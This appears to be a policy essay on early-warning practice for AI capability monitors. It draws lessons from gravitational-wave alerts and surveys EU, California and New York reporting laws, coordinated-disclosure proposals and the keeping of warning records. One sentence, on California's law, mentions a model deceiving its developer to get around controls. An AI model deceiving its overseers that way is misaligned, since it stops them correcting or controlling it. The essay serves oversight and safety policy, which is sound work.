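Astronomers who study gravitational waves send out early alerts and correct them later. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors, in the United States, Italy and Japan, measure tiny distortions of space from colliding black holes and neutron stars. Some collisions may also produce light that soon fades, so astronomers need to know quickly where to point their telescopes.

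*Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Several programs search the detector data continuously. Each candidate signal gets a false-alarm rate, an estimate of how often noise alone would produce something that strong. Software then groups candidates that arrive within a second of each other, so that a collision detected by several programs doesn't trigger several alerts. It adds the probable type of object and a map of the likely position, and publishes the alert automatically if the false-alarm rate is below a threshold set in advance.

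*Swiftly chasing gravitational waves across the sky in real-time* (2024) reports a median delay of about 34 seconds between the collision and the arrival of the alert. Moving the data and finding the signal take 5–10 seconds each, and making the sky map takes about one second. Estimating the properties of the source and preparing the alert take most of the remaining time.

Scientists review significant candidates after the automatic alert and retract the ones that look like noise. According to *Open data from the third observing run* (2023), the collaboration's public database, GraceDB, lists every alert from that run. Scientists retracted 24 of the 80, or 30%. In the first part of the fourth run, they retracted 11 of 92 significant alerts, or 12%. The true share of false alarms is somewhat higher, because later analysis doesn't confirm every alert that survives the first review.

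The system can also send an alert shortly before two neutron stars collide, using the weaker early part of the signal. By October 2024 the astronomers had retracted every such alert in the fourth run. Even a correct alert would have been of little use, because processing took about as long as the intended head start. Similarly, a private notice from an AI monitor on the first day is of little use if the recipients take two weeks to read it.

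Rehearsals can reveal such delays. In a week-long test, the astronomers added simulated signals to simulated detector noise and ran the whole system on the combined data. A monitor could similarly send a made-up score through its own procedure, with recipients who have agreed to take part, and time both the warning and the withdrawal.

The comparison with AI fails partly because astronomers have much more practice. The first two parts of the fourth run produced 289 confident detections, while an AI monitor may see only a few possible jumps a year. Astronomers can also measure how often noise looks like a signal. Nobody has a large set of AI results known to contain no jump, so a monitor's false-alarm rate is mostly guesswork.

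A false gravitational-wave alert wastes some telescope time, but a false alarm about AI can delay a product or lead to a bad rule. An AI developer can also withhold data or dispute a warning, and an attacker can read it. An AI monitor therefore can't base its own limits on the astronomers' figures of 34 seconds and 12%. Their procedure is still worth copying, especially the threshold set in advance, the automatic first message and the public retractions.

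### What the law requires developers to report

The main reporting laws apply to developers, and their short deadlines mostly concern incidents. The deadlines below come from the laws and the EU's Code of Practice as adopted. Legislators may amend them, so a monitor should check the current texts before relying on these deadlines.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a capability finding trigger it? |
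|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice to the Commission | A model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Two weeks | Yes, but only when a model first comes under the rules for systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | A serious incident | Without undue delay; under the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
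| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |

The EU notice depends on capability in principle, but in practice a developer usually knows from the training compute that its model qualifies. A later jump in a model already covered by the rules doesn't trigger a second notice. Developers that signed the voluntary Code of Practice also promise to update their risk reports if a model's abilities change enough to undermine the earlier assessment. That promise covers a capability finding, but developers only have to make the update within a reasonable time.

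*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) counts California's law among several new legal frameworks relevant to the loss of control over AI. A high score on a hacking test is not enough to count as an incident under that law. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

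California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A jump inside the company could appear in these summaries, but the frontier can grow by 77% in three months at the 110-day doubling time. A monitor that wants capability findings within days needs an agreement with the developer, because these laws won't provide them that quickly.

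### Proposals for sharing findings sooner

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a reporting system for this gap after interviewing 66 experts. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for both protection and harm, such as finding software flaws. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately so the software's maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

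The system has three roles: finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders discover the capability, and may be developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. The coordinator, preferably in the US government, collects their reports, decides which ones matter and passes those on to defenders, who act on them. For a hacking ability, defenders would include the government's cybersecurity agency, AI companies and the operators of power grids.

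In one of the proposal's hypothetical scenarios, a developer notices a leap in hacking ability partway through a training run and reports it directly to the coordinator. The coordinator alerts the cybersecurity agency, which then verifies the evaluation. The first report therefore works like a private notice, sent before anyone outside the company has checked the result. Governments could also order tests of similar models to see whether the ability is already widespread, which would help a monitor decide whether one model or several had jumped.

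O'Brien and colleagues recognise that early reporting could overwhelm the coordinator. If the law doesn't define dual-use capabilities clearly, companies may report everything to avoid liability. They recommend a common vocabulary for sorting reports by urgency, and a named lead agency for each kind of danger. Reports would be easier to sort if each one stated a probability and listed the checks still to be done.

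The proposal relied partly on reporting duties in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But some of it needs no new law. Developers can prepare in advance by writing a response plan, getting to know the relevant defenders and setting up a way for independent researchers to report capabilities.

Keeping a finding private gives defenders more time only if attackers don't know the capability exists or can't access a model that has it. Once the weights are public and people have noticed what the model can do, secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

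Others want more evidence made public from the start. METR has published a proposal for keeping people better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues for putting disclosure before audits because auditors can verify a claim only if there is an accepted way to measure it, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. She also argues that the field can't develop safety standards if outsiders have to rely on private judgements.

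Whether to warn privately or publicly depends on the danger. Defenders can patch software during a few weeks of secrecy, so a private report about a hacking ability may prevent attacks. There is no comparable patch for a loss of control or for faster AI research, and experts still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. Publishing that evidence early lets more people test the interpretation, although some details could help competitors speed up.

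Evaluators also need agreements that let them raise an alarm between reports. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends that evaluators inside a company work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with clear ways to escalate findings. These matter most for a capability jump because, without them, a finding made at a random time would wait an average of six or seven weeks for the next quarterly report. That is longer than the four checks in the example take when run at the same time.

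In its spring pilot with four developers, METR gave each company a private report, then sent all of them a draft of the public report a week before publication. This sensibly gave the companies notice without requiring their approval. But until a company had approved some of its non-public information for publication, it could leave the pilot without anyone being told. METR offered this partly to preserve its working relationships. In an agreement about warnings, the same term would let a developer leave unannounced just after a worrying result, so the evaluator should at least be free to disclose its departure.

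### Keeping a record of past warnings

A monitor can correct its thresholds only if it records what happened after each signal. The record should include the signals it dismissed on the first day as well as the ones that led to a warning. For each, it needs:

- the dates of the first result, each check, the decision to warn, each notice and any withdrawal;
- the probability the monitor gave at each stage;
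- the final finding, or a note that nobody settled the question;
- what recipients did, and what a false alarm cost them.

A monitor can first use the record to test its probabilities. Suppose it has sent 20 provisional warnings at about 50% and only four proved real. If the probabilities had been right, the chance of four or fewer real jumps would have been 0.6%, so the monitor is almost certainly overconfident. If only one of five warnings had proved real, the chance of at most one would have been 19%, and the record wouldn't yet prove much. Several monitors could reach a useful number sooner by pooling their records, provided they count each jump only once, even if more than one of them reported it.

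Even a short record can improve the starting estimate. Suppose the monitor began with a 30% chance that a signal is real and gave that guess the same weight as ten past cases, three of them real. If six of the next ten signals are real, the new estimate is nine out of 20, or 45%. A signal that passes the same two quick checks then has a 68% chance of being real, instead of 52%.

The record also shows whether the monitor has the right threshold for warning. If recipients report that false alarms did twice as much harm as expected, a 20% threshold rises to 33%.

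The dates show where a faster process would help. If most of the delay comes between the last check and the decision to warn, faster tests won't shorten it much. The median for each stage is more useful than the average, because one four-month wait for access can pull the average well above the usual time.

Missed jumps are harder to record because the monitor sent no warning. The astronomers can find theirs by comparing the catalogue of events with the alerts in GraceDB. A collision that they first detected in later analysis appears only in the catalogue. An AI monitor could do the same once a year by listing the jumps that later evidence confirmed and checking what it had sent about each one. Without that comparison, a monitor could lower its false-alarm rate and seem to improve just by warning less often.

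Someone outside the monitor's team should decide whether each warning was right, using criteria written before the checks finished. The monitor can publish a record of its public warnings as it goes and add the private ones once disclosing them is no longer dangerous.
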